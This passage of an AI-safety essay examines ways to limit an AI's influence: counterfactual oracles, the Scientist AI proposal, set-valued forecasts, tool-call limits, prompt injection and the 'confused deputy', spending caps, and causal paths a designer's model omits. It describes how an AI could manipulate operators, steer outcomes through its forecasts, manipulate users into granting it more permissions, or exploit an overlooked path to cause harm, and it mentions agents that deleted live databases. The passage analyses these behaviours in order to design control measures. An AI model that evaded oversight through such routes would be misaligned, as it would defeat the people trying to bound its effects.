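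An answer that persuaded the operators to release the oracle would not increase its reward, because the oracle has already received a reward of zero by the time they read the answer. It therefore has no reason to write such an answer, however clever it is and however much text it can produce.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was erased before anyone saw it, the company earned its fixed profit, which was 25 for the first company, 24 for the second, and so on down to 0. If people saw the forecast, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned only from the erased forecasts.

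The oracle's error fell to zero on unpublished forecasts but not on published ones. For example, if a company would earn 6 with nobody reading the forecast, the trained oracle predicts 6. When people read that prediction, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

The self-consistent forecast, x, has to satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. Other forecasts would have other effects:

| Published forecast | Actual profit |
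|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 64.2 |

An oracle optimizing for this company's profit could announce 100. The counterfactual oracle announces 6 because that would be the correct answer if nobody read it. Announcing 6 still raises the profit by 30%, but the oracle did not choose the answer for that purpose.

The experiment shows that a network can learn the intended behaviour in a very simple setting. It does not test whether the design restrains an AI that tries to manipulate people, because this network could only output a number and had no way to plan.

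### What can go wrong with an erasure

The automatic scoring system has to be beyond the oracle's influence, and it can only score questions with measurable answers. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when an erasure has hidden the oracle's answer. Training is also slow because the oracle learns only from erasures. If one answer in 100 is erased, the operators have to ask 100 questions, on average, for each one the oracle learns from.

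The operators must also accept that they will never get an answer to an erased question. If they ask a second oracle, the first may predict this and base its forecast on a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again for this reason, but Rubi and Johannes think operators would probably ask again anyway, perhaps in different words. Answers to related questions could also reveal much of what the erasure was supposed to hide.

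Other people's oracles cause the same problem. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own forecast but people still read the other one. In the example of the company with a fixed profit of 6, if investors react in the usual way to one forecast when the other is erased, the first oracle's best answer is 4.2 plus 60% of the second's forecast, and vice versa. Both forecasts are then correct only if both are 10.5, which is the self-consistent forecast again. If there were several self-consistent answers, as for the founder, the two oracles could settle on any of them.

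One alternative is to ask the oracle about a world in which it doesn't exist. But people in that world would still want an answer and might build another oracle. Ruling out all oracles avoids this, but the forecast may then be of little use because it describes a world so unlike the real one. Nobody knows how to train an AI to make such forecasts, because the imagined world never produces outcomes to learn from.

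### Heitzig's objection

Even if the erasure works perfectly, the operators get an answer to a slightly different question. Heitzig points out that anyone who reads a forecast knows that its premise, "assuming I never learn this answer", is false. People consult oracles to act on what they learn, and the forecast leaves out the effects of those actions.

Under Heitzig's formula, the founder has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. A counterfactual oracle would therefore announce 40%, but this would discourage people and lower the real chance to about 31%. If someone corrected the forecast to 31%, the chance would fall again, to about 23%.

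The objection is about usefulness rather than safety. The 26-company experiment had already shown the same error, and its designers accepted it to remove the motive to manipulate. The error is small for questions such as when a volcano will erupt, because forecasts don't affect eruptions. It is largest for markets, elections and epidemics, where people may most want an oracle's help.

Counterfactual questions need not assume that nobody reads the answer. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking a system during training how likely an event would be if the system output a particular number, then repeating the question for other numbers. Heitzig's objection doesn't apply to this version, since one of the numbers can be the answer that people actually read.

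### Training without feedback from consequences

Bengio and colleagues use this kind of question in their own proposal, the Scientist AI. Its forecasts can still influence the world, but they try to ensure that the AI never learns to exploit that influence. The core of the system is a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements. Its training target is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follows from some initial beliefs and a fixed body of data.

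Most of the training data record who said what. If the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards appears on a website, the data record only that the website published it in a certain year. The predictor then has to infer the best explanation for the claim, which may be that its author is mistaken. Bengio and colleagues hope this will teach it to explain people's goals without adopting them, whereas a model that simply imitates human text might adopt them.

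Their main rule is that the effects of the predictor's answers must never influence its training. This excludes both reinforcement learning on real-world results and some practices that look harmless. Suppose a company tries out two versions of a forecasting model for a month and keeps the one with fewer errors. If one version makes announcements that push startups towards near-certain failure, its forecasts will be more accurate, and the company will keep it without ever having wanted a model that ruins startups. Developers may record what happened and include it in the data for a later training run, but may not use it to choose between versions.

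Bengio and colleagues use a marker that moves one step left or right at a time to illustrate the kind of steering they want to prevent. The probability of a step to the right equals the published forecast if the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor with the goal of getting the marker to position 10 could announce 75% whenever the marker was to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it was to the right. This would move the marker to 10 and keep it near there without a false forecast.

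They define a mathematical symmetry that rules this out. A predictor with this symmetry may not treat futures differently if its initial beliefs don't distinguish between them, so any pull towards 10 has to come with an equal pull towards −10. A pull towards 0 is still allowed, because it treats positive and negative numbers alike. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they do not analyse.

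### Who picks the number

To deal with performative prediction, Bengio and colleagues separate predicting the effects of an answer from choosing which answer to publish. The predictor treats publication as an intervention, like the clerk's typing in 417 at the foundation. For each number the system might announce to the founder, the predictor estimates the resulting probability of success: 0.1 if the system announces 0.1, about 0.31 if it announces 0.4, and 0.9 if it announces 0.9. Each of these probabilities has a single correct value, so the predictor has no choice to make.

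Ordinary software around the predictor then selects the number to publish. If several are self-consistent, it follows written criteria that auditors can inspect, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none is, it can publish the one with the smallest mismatch. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest another criterion, choosing the answer that commits least about the future.

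This makes the choice visible, but whoever writes the rule for choosing an answer still makes that choice, and steers the world through it. A rule to choose the least harmful answer might lead the AI to announce 0.9 for both the founder and her closest competitor, although the investors only have enough money for one of them.

The predictor's estimates may also be poor. The system publishes only one number for each question, so nobody sees what would have happened if it had published a different one. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes, so that the predictor can learn from them. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately is an open problem.

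### The shape of the safety bound

The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with a filter that withholds risky answers, would raise the odds of this event by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering at all. The bound is:

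P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The predictors that random initialization could produce can be grouped by how far their answers are from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share of a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

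This has the same form as the selection bound, in which a limit of k bits could multiply a small risk by at most 2^k. Unlike the number of outputs of a k-bit channel, C and R can't be calculated directly, so most of the argument is about why they should be small.

For R, the reason is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users over 100 critical replies each, it would have to misjudge 10,000 replies in the same direction. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors in a neural network tend to be correlated. A network that misjudges one kind of reply may misjudge it every time, so the true probability could be far higher.

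C should be small because training gives the predictor no information about which errors would cause harm. The predictor could still learn harmful errors by accident if they correlated with something training rewards. The theorem assumes this effect is limited. Researchers could disprove a proposed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors, but a failed search would not prove there are few.

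The wider safety argument also depends on the ideal predictor being safe when it gives many answers in a row, because small risks that pass the filter separately might add up. It assumes that nobody has rigged the data or the initial beliefs to produce a harmful result. It also depends on a working method for labelling who said what. Bengio and colleagues list what this method must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm.

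Their guarantee covers only harm that comes from hidden goals in the predictor itself. It excludes harm that a single mistake could cause, honest errors due to too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and dangers that the data give no reason to expect. They leave for later work the case of several predictors that influence one another, which also caused problems for the counterfactual oracle.

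An honest forecast can ruin a bank even if the AI has no hidden goal. The filter might withhold the forecast, but only if the designers had thought to include bank runs in their definition of harm.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig's own solution is to give the oracle no choice of answer. The oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and a rule fixed in advance determines which set.

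The set has to remain correct however people use it. Told that her chance is between 0.1 and 0.4, the founder might focus on the bottom of the range, or on the top, or on all of it. Each of these readings would lead her and her investors to act differently and so produce a different real probability. Heitzig requires the reported set, C, to contain all of these probabilities and nothing else:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

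Here C′ is any subset of the set that a reader might adopt, and f(C′) is the resulting probability. The empty set counts as a subset and stands for no answer. Many sets may meet this condition, so the rule is to report the smallest. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest one exists and that it lies inside all the others.

The oracle can find this set by starting with no answer and adding each probability that results. For the founder, giving no answer leads to 0.4, so the oracle adds 0.4. Announcing 0.4 leads to 0.31, which it also adds, and later steps add values closer and closer to 0.1. If the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, and people react to a range no more extremely than to the numbers in it, the range runs from the probability with no answer to the self-consistent value that someone would reach by asking repeatedly. For the founder, the range would be 0.1 to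 0.4.

In Heitzig's full example, vague answers unsettle the founder, and the smallest set covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although both would come true if the oracle announced them. Heitzig therefore offers a second rule that includes every self-consistent value, which gives a range from 0.1 to 0.9. This range is more even-handed but gives the founder very little information.

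If the question isn't performative, the set shrinks to a single number, the ordinary forecast. For performative questions, the rule removes the oracle's freedom to pick a favourite, provided its estimates of people's reactions are accurate. Small errors in those estimates can change the range a great deal. If the founder's chance with no answer were 0.79, the range would run from 0.1 to 0.79, because repeated forecasts would drift down to 0.1. If the oracle instead estimated that chance at 0.81, it would report 0.81 to 0.9. An AI that could deliberately shift this one estimate by two percentage points would regain most of its freedom to choose its answer.

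Heitzig would fix this by training the part of the system that makes estimates only for accuracy and having a separate search apply the rule. The search could also serve as the written criterion that Bengio and colleagues need for choosing among self-consistent answers, although their system publishes one number and Heitzig's publishes a set. But Heitzig also leaves open how to estimate reactions to answers that nobody has announced.

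### Influence without an aim

When a forecaster predicts rain, people buy umbrellas, whether or not the forecaster profits from the sales. These designs try to give the AI no stake in the effects of its predictions. If they work, they limit steering, because the AI no longer picks its answers for their effects. They don't reduce the number of people who read the predictions or how strongly those people react.

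The effects can still be large. In the 26-company experiment, the companies would earn 325 in total if nobody read any forecasts. If the trained oracle published all of them, the total would rise to 422.5, although its objective doesn't include anyone's profits. Under Heitzig's formula, the founder has a 40% chance of success if she never asks the oracle. If she asks and the oracle has to report the smallest self-consistent set, which leaves it nothing to choose, her chance falls to about 22%.

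This kind of limit also depends on the AI's goals. A counterfactual oracle is safe only if it cares about nothing except its reward for unread answers, whereas a ten-bit channel carries only ten bits whatever the AI's goals are. But a counterfactual oracle can give long, detailed answers, which won't fit through a ten-bit channel.

People can use a forecast to influence events even if the AI did not intend it to. They decide which questions to ask, when to ask them and whether to publish the answers. An investor who has bet against a shaky bank could ask a disinterested oracle how likely the bank is to fail, wait until the honest answer was 0.9, and pay a newspaper to print it.

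## Fixed tool calls and the automated systems behind them

Software usually carries out a tool call as soon as it arrives, whereas a newspaper editor can decide not to print a forecast. A designer might therefore give an AI a short, fixed list of permitted calls. The list determines which programs the AI can start, but not everything those programs will do or how other systems will react to them.

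### From text to action

A language model only produces text, so it cannot send an email by itself. The software around it, called the harness, scans that text for tool calls. Each call names a tool and supplies its arguments, which for an email tool are an address, a subject line and a message. The harness checks the form of the call, runs the tool and gives the result to the model as new input. The model then produces another call or a final answer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop like this one.

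In a typed call, each argument has a declared type, such as a number, a date or text. The service that receives the call can check who sent it, reject it if an argument has the wrong form, and keep a record. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, consider typed calls the most legible way for an agent to act, but add that a short call may affect a live bank or hospital.

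Declaring a tool's argument as text does not limit what the text says. A message sent with a "send email" tool can hold anything that a chat window can, and the AI also chooses who receives it. The AI can use it to persuade people, give them instructions or offer them work. Other tools carry text less obviously. For example, a calendar entry has a title, and a web search sends its query to another company.

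### Ten calls from five tools

Permitted calls can also combine into sequences that nobody reviewed. Suppose the foundation gives its AI five tools: one each for reading a proposal, reading the foundation's accounts, searching the web, adding a calendar entry and sending an email. The AI may make ten calls before a person looks at its work. This limit is realistic, as 68% of organisations deploying agents in a survey Stein cites typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

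Assume at first that the tools are buttons with no arguments. The email button, for example, always sends a summary of everything the AI has opened so far to the foundation's mailing list. The number of possible sequences is then:

5^10 = 9,765,625

Choosing one of these sequences takes about 23 bits. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would check them all in a hundredth of a second.

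Reading the accounts and then sending an email discloses the accounts to the whole mailing list, though neither action does any harm by itself. This happens in about 6.1 million of the sequences, or 62%. Reviewers who approved the five buttons one at a time could easily miss this risk. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the standard behind the tools in Stein's study, say that the safety of a tool that searches emails likewise depends on what other tools the agent has. Users often combine tools from several suppliers, so no supplier sees the whole set.

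A rule about sequences can help. If the harness blocks the email button once the AI has opened the accounts, about 3.7 million sequences remain, and none of them leaks the accounts. But the review has to start again whenever someone adds a tool. Adding a sixth button, for example, raises the number of sequences to about 60 million, and 84% of them use the new button at least once.

Now suppose that each call also carries one argument of 100 characters, and that each character can be any of the 95 letters, digits, symbols and spaces on an English keyboard. The number of sequences becomes:

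5^10 × 95^1,000

The number of possible sequences of tool calls has 1,985 digits, so choosing one takes about 6,600 bits. The choice of tools accounts for only 23 of those bits. If the AI had to write ordinary English, the arguments would carry only about 1,000 bits, but that still allows far too many cases for anyone to check them all.

Replacing free text with short menus still leaves too many sequences of calls to check individually. If each of five tools accepts only 20 approved arguments, there are 100 possible calls and 100^10 sequences of ten calls. A computer checking a billion sequences per second would take about 3,000 years to check them all. A designer can still prove that no sequence breaks a simple rule, such as a ban on sending emails after opening the accounts, without checking each sequence, but has to think of the rule first.

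### The confused deputy

An AI's request may reach a program that has wider rights than the AI does. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the classic example, a "nearly true story" from a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held both its statistics and the company's billing records. One customer gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler wrote its notes over the records.

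The compiler was a confused deputy because it had authority from both the customer and the company and no way to keep the two authorities separate. Its code was correct when the programmers wrote it and, according to Hardy, became wrong only when the company gave the compiler the extra permission.

Hardy preferred to have customers hand over a "capability", which identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Similarly, a hotel porter who carries only the key a guest handed over, rather than a master key, can put a suitcase only in a room the guest could already open. Programming the compiler to refuse certain file names would not have been a good solution, because the directory held other sensitive files and some customers might have had legitimate reasons to write there.

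The foundation could have the same problem if its AI is only allowed to file expense claims, but the accounting program that processes them can pay anyone. The effects the AI can have would then depend on the program's permissions as well as its own, and a list of the AI's permissions would not show this.

### Data that changes what a program does

Even a program without extra rights can behave in ways its programmers did not intend when it receives input they did not expect. Spreadsheet software used to convert the gene name SEPT2 to the date 2 September. The biologists who typed it in were only entering data, but their input triggered a change to the cell. Programmers test their work on the inputs they think of, and those tests do not guarantee how it will behave on others.

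Language models are especially prone to this because they take in instructions and data as one stream of text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the technology "inherently does not distinguish between the two" and suggests thinking of it as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can train models to favour genuine instructions, or mark which parts of the input are data, but both methods add a distinction that isn't built into the system.

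A stranger's web page might therefore redirect the foundation's AI. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's name for an agent's combined ability to read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages out. The foundation's five tools provide all three abilities.

The same weakness matters when the AI is the sender. If another organisation's AI assistant reads an email from the AI and mistakes a sentence for an instruction, the first AI can cause effects through the assistant's tools, although its own list of permitted calls includes none of them.

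### What tools developers give to agents

Stein found the study's 177,436 tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and in Smithery, a registry of agent tools. The search returned 73,338 possible servers, the small programs that make tools available to agents. Removing duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly described tools left 19,388. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified each tool as perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) or action (changing something outside the agent). As a check, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

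Action tools make up only 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%. Among servers from registered companies, that share rose from 21% to 71%.

Agents are also getting more general tools. Servers that give access to an unconstrained environment, such as a web browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved tools that can act. A list of permitted calls does little to limit an agent if one of those calls lets it click anywhere on the screen. Stein notes that the risks of a tool for transferring cryptocurrency are clear, while a browser tool can download either a file the user needs or malware.

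The list of approved tools may not stay fixed, because an agent that can run code may be able to write itself a tool that nobody approved. AI coding agents helped write 62% of the new servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

Download figures are only a rough guide to what agents do. They count installations rather than calls and miss tools that run on remote servers. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data. Each installation also counts as one use of every tool on the server, so a server with nine tools for reading files and one for deleting them adds nine uses for perception and one for action, even if the agent only deletes files. Many of the downloads probably come from developers trying things out. These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but they would explain the rise in action tools only if the biases had changed a great deal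 in 16 months.

### The false tweet of April 2013

A single call can have a very large effect if other automated systems react to it. Posting on social media takes one call with one text argument, and a false post sent by people suggests what such a call from an AI could do. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and posted "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". The sender belonged to the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, according to charges that the US Department of Justice later unsealed. KQED, a broadcaster, counted 71 characters in the post, so it would have fitted into one of the 100-character arguments in the foundation's example.

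Baldauf and Mollner (2016) date the post to 1:07:50 p.m. in New York in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, stood at about 1,578. By 1:10 p.m. it had fallen to 1,563, a loss of about 1%, or $136 billion, Wang, Kisling and Lam (2013) reported that afternoon in *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans*. An AP journalist announced the hack at 1:10:02. The index recovered within three minutes and ended the day up 1%.

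Much of the effect came from the AP's reputation. The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013) quotes a hedge-fund manager who thought the market would not have crashed if he had sent the tweet. The hackers used the AP's authority, much as the customer at Hardy's company had used the compiler's.

Experts disagreed about what started the selling. Eric Hunsader of the research firm Nanex said in *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) that the first high-speed traders reacted 15 seconds after the post, although most trading programs respond within milliseconds. He concluded that people probably made the first trades and that programs trained to follow the market then joined in. *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) reported instead that a program searching for combinations such as "explosion" and "White House" had set off the fall, and that a fairly small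 firm could have been running it. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which sells machine-readable news, told the Press Herald that "explosions" or "Obama" alone would not have triggered selling, but that adding "White House" made a combination even the slowest computer would detect.

The evidence may never settle this. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* points out that causal claims are hard to establish because the crash was very fast and the algorithms are trade secrets. But both accounts include programs that reacted to other programs. Traders also told Wang and colleagues that stop-loss orders, which automatically sell shares when the price falls to a set level, may have made the fall worse. People contributed too. One gold trader withdrew every bid and offer when prices began to look strange, which left fewer people to trade with.

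Some automated systems did not react to the tweet, though the same 71 characters had a large effect on other receivers. Rogow describes trading firms whose programs compared the tweet with other news sources, broader market movements and the location it came from, and shut themselves off when nothing confirmed the report.

The hackers could probably foresee that the market would fall, but they had little control over the details. Baldauf and Mollner found that, of 2,367 securities on the Toronto exchange, 489 fell in the two minutes or so before the AP's denial, 219 rose and 1,405 ended where they had started. The rest could not be classified. Mining shares tended to rise and bank shares to fall.

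The index's quick recovery did not undo every effect. Anyone who sold at the bottom had to pay more to buy the shares back. The fastest traders withdrew their outdated offers in time, which left slower traders with more of the bad trades.

A similar chain of reactions in April 2025 involved more people. An account on X with over 850,000 followers posted a false headline about a pause in US tariffs. Analysts on the television channel CNBC discussed it live, and Reuters then published it, citing CNBC. According to Michigan Public (2025), the stock market's value swung by $2.4 trillion in ten minutes.

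### Logs, labels and undo buttons

Defenders of fixed tool calls can reply that designers have far more control over a typed call than over a paragraph of advice. Zhu and Cai write that a harness can log calls, limit their rate and cost, ask a person to approve risky ones and save checkpoints so that operators can recover from mistakes. They think a coding agent may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that clicks through an account, because people can test the code and see exactly which lines changed. However, they found more convincing evidence that agents can act in new ways than evidence that operators can reliably check and reverse those actions.

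A harness can use labels to identify which calls need care. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's supplier state whether the tool only reads, whether its changes destroy anything, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with an "open world" of outside parties. If the supplier doesn't state one of these, the harness should assume the riskier answer. But a dishonest supplier can label a file-deleting tool as read-only. The protocol's maintainers therefore describe the labels as hints. For anyone who needs a guarantee, they recommend network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs).

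Reversibility helps only with effects that stay inside the system. Stein mentions mistakes in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. A backup can restore a deleted database, but no one can make strangers forget a diagnosis they have read. A harness could hold every outgoing email for an hour so that a person can cancel it, but deleting an email changes little once someone has read it.

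Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish an AI's affordances from its permissions. Affordances are the AI's resources and opportunities for affecting the world, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. For the foundation's AI, the email account is an affordance, and being allowed to write drafts but not send them is a permission. Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task needs each affordance, considering every action the affordance could enable, and then granting only the permissions the task needs. Considering every action is feasible for a tool that moves money between two accounts, but not for a web browser.

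They also warn that a more capable future AI might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances or permissions. If a manager can lift a limit on request, the limit's reliability depends on how well the manager resists manipulation.

### When a cap holds

A cap on amounts limits size directly, which a limit on bits cannot do. If the foundation's bank lets the AI pay out at most $500 a day, the account cannot lose more than that through the AI's payments, however clever its plan and whoever receives the money.

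This holds only if the cap applies to the total. A limit of $50 per payment still allows the AI to spend $50,000 in a thousand payments. Spending by every copy of the AI, through every route to the money, must count towards the same total, and the AI must have no way to change the software that enforces the cap.

Even then, the cap only limits what leaves the account. The AI might spend the $500 on an advertisement that starts a damaging rumour. To limit the damage further downstream, the designer also needs to know how much each later stage can amplify what it receives:

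final effect ≤ cap × g1 × g2 × ...

Here g1 is the largest factor by which the first stage can multiply its input, g2 is the same factor for the second stage, and so on. If a supplier gives the foundation at most $2 of goods on credit for each dollar it receives, and nothing else happens, $500 in payments leads to at most $1,000 of debt.

Often no fixed factor limits how much an automated system can amplify an AI's output. A two-kilowatt heater can supply at most 48 kilowatt-hours of heat in a day, whatever signals it receives. But if it sets fire to the curtains, most of the heat comes from the burning house, which the heater's limit doesn't restrict. Similarly, a one-cent fall in a share price can trigger stop-loss orders to sell a million shares.

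Designers can deal with this by capping the quantity they care about. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large fall, whatever caused it. The cap still has to be set at the right level. Wang and colleagues note that in 2013 trading in most shares paused only after a loss of 10% in five minutes, so a fall of 1% did not trigger a pause. At the time, regulators were phasing in a rule that forbids trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. This limits how fast a price can fall, but not how far, because the permitted range moves down with the average.

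Delaying an automated system's response can be enough when a correction is on its way. The AP journalist's warning came 132 seconds after the false tweet, so a delay of a few minutes before automated selling might have prevented much of the fall. The delay would not have helped if the report had been true, or if nobody had been able to deny it.

Caps on individual agents do not limit what many agents do together. Stein raises the possibility of an "agent bank run", in which many financial agents withdraw money at once. If a million customers each have an agent that may withdraw $500 a day, the agents can take out $500 million in a day without any exceeding its limit. Such a run is still hypothetical, but the number of public servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

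An organisation that runs all the agents can cap their combined withdrawals. Reid and colleagues point out that this control is lost when agents from different organisations meet on a shared platform or the open internet, because failures can come from interactions that no single organisation controls. The bank could still cap total withdrawals, however many agents took part. But the cap would also turn away customers who needed their money that day, and news of it might lead customers of rival banks to withdraw theirs.

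## Paths missing from the designer's causal model

Limits on an AI's effects can have consequences that their designer does not predict if the designer's causal model is incomplete. Similarly, a withdrawal cap at one bank can start a run on another, and a designer whose model includes only the first bank will not predict that run.

### When a limit carries over to the world

Suppose a designer's graph contains no path from an AI's output, O, to some harm, Y. Within the graph, it follows that:

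P(Y | O is set to o) is the same for every output o

If the designer's graph has no path from the AI's output O to an outcome Y, it implies that O does not affect Y. This is guaranteed to hold in the world only if the world has no such path either. The graph cannot establish that, because the designer assumed it when deciding which arrows to draw. Similarly, a graph may include some paths from O to Y and imply that no output raises the probability of Y above 1%, but that limit is guaranteed to hold in the world only if the rules for those paths are accurate and there are no other paths.

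The designer doesn't have to list everything in the world. The graph can safely omit intermediate steps and paths that never lead to Y. A missing path can even make the world safer than the graph implies, for example if a customs officer the designer forgot would stop a dangerous delivery. The open-world argument shows only that a proof about a graph gives no protection against paths the graph omits, not that such paths exist.

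A designer can overlook a channel out of the system, such as a forgotten network cable, or a receiver, which is a person, program or institution that reacts to a permitted output. Better isolation can remove overlooked channels, but it doesn't stop permitted outputs from reaching overlooked receivers, because those outputs travel through the channel that the designer deliberately left open.

### One number in 1,024

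The foundation might post the number of each winning proposal on its website. The designer's graph covers the foundation, the laboratory and the research results, but it has no path from the number to a fire at a chemical warehouse in another city.

However, the warehouse has a purchasing program that reads the foundation's website and orders what the winning laboratory is likely to need. If proposal 613 wins, the program will order two chemicals that the staff will store side by side, and the probability of a fire is 0.9. None of the other 1,023 numbers can cause a fire.

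The designer could test the system by posting random numbers and waiting to see what happens. The probability that at least one of n tests posts 613 is:

1 − (1023/1024)^n

The chance that 613 comes up at least once is about 9% in a hundred tests and 62% in a thousand. The chance of seeing a fire is slightly lower, about 8% and 58%, because 613 doesn't always cause one. An AI that knows about the purchasing program and is trying to cause a fire can name 613 on its first attempt.

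Since there are only 1,024 numbers, the designer could instead try each one once, which would be impossible for free text. But if the tests use a private copy of the website, they don't reach the warehouse and can't reveal the problem. If they use the real website, a test will probably burn down the warehouse before the designer knows about it.

An AI that knows nothing about the purchasing program might still name 613 because it is the best proposal. If the proposal's quality is unrelated to the warehouse, the chance of an accidental fire is about 1 in 1,100.

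### The chance that the argument is wrong

Any estimate of a very small risk depends on an argument that might contain a mistake. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put it, an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The probability that people actually care about is:

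P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A proof that X is impossible makes only the first term zero. Ord and his co-authors give the example of a report that puts a risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

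A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Flaws can also stay hidden. A bug in a standard Java search routine went unnoticed for nine years because it caused errors only on very large lists.

They divide the possible flaws into those in the theory, the model and the calculations. A missing path is a flaw in the model. Similarly, an astronomer who estimates the chance of an asteroid impact has to decide whether to include only the Earth and the asteroid in the model or other planets too.

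An AI can make such a flaw much more dangerous. An astronomer who leaves a planet out of a calculation doesn't make an asteroid more likely to hit the Earth, so the probability of a collision given that flaw may still be low. But an AI that has a harmful goal can use the missing path if its own model of the world includes it. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand and the AI can then succeed with probability 0.9, the total risk is about 1 in 1,100, not one in a million.

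If the estimate is one in a billion, a mistake has probably made it too low, because almost any other value would be higher. A second argument makes it less likely that every argument is flawed, but only if it is independent of the first. Two engineers who learned from the same textbooks might both forget about programs that read websites.

### Chess, tic-tac-toe and air conditioning

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives a more general reason to expect missing paths, which is that people can't think of everything a more intelligent agent might do. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if its possible strategies don't all fit inside a person's mind. For example, a novice can't foresee a strong chess program's moves, because anyone who could would be able to play as well as the program. But the novice knows the program won't knock over the board. The program is therefore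 cognitively uncontainable in chess but easy to contain in the wider world.

A more capable opponent would have more options. The rules of chess describe how the pieces move, but a player in a real room could also bribe or distract the other player, or secretly switch two pieces. This makes a real game of chess a "rich domain", meaning that it has too many strategies for people to search and that no known rules exclude every surprise. *Advanced agent properties*, on Arbital, the website where Yudkowsky published these ideas, also counts human psychology as a rich domain.

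Tic-tac-toe is not a rich domain, so even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. Yudkowsky adds that this is true only if the machine is confined to the game. If it could use its circuits as a radio to get onto the internet, it could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

In the strong form of uncontainability, people wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it. Someone in the 11th century could understand cooling a house with river water, but if they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to think it would work, because they wouldn't know the physics.

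These ideas rest on two claims, and neither shows that a harmful path exists in a particular case. One is that almost everything in the world affects almost everything else. This may well be true, but most of these effects are useless for steering. For example, a thrown pebble slightly changes the gravitational pull on the Moon, but nobody could steer the Moon with pebbles. A path is dangerous only if its effects are large and an AI that wants to exploit it can predict them.

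The other claim is about human ignorance. Arbital concludes that people may be unable to put a low upper limit on how well a strongly uncontainable agent can do. That doesn't mean the agent will do well. The person in the 11th century would be just as puzzled by a sketch of a machine that does nothing, so their confusion is no evidence that a particular sketch will cool the house.

The foundation's AI has fewer possible outputs than tic-tac-toe has positions (5,478), and ten bits are far too few to describe an air conditioner to someone who has never seen one. Unlike in tic-tac-toe, however, no set of rules determines what can follow when the foundation announces number 613. Restricting the AI's outputs makes them easy to list, but their consequences still occur in a rich domain, which is a good reason not to treat the chance of a missing path as zero. Showing that such a path exists would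 require finding one, like the purchasing program.

### Tests with an unexpected internet connection

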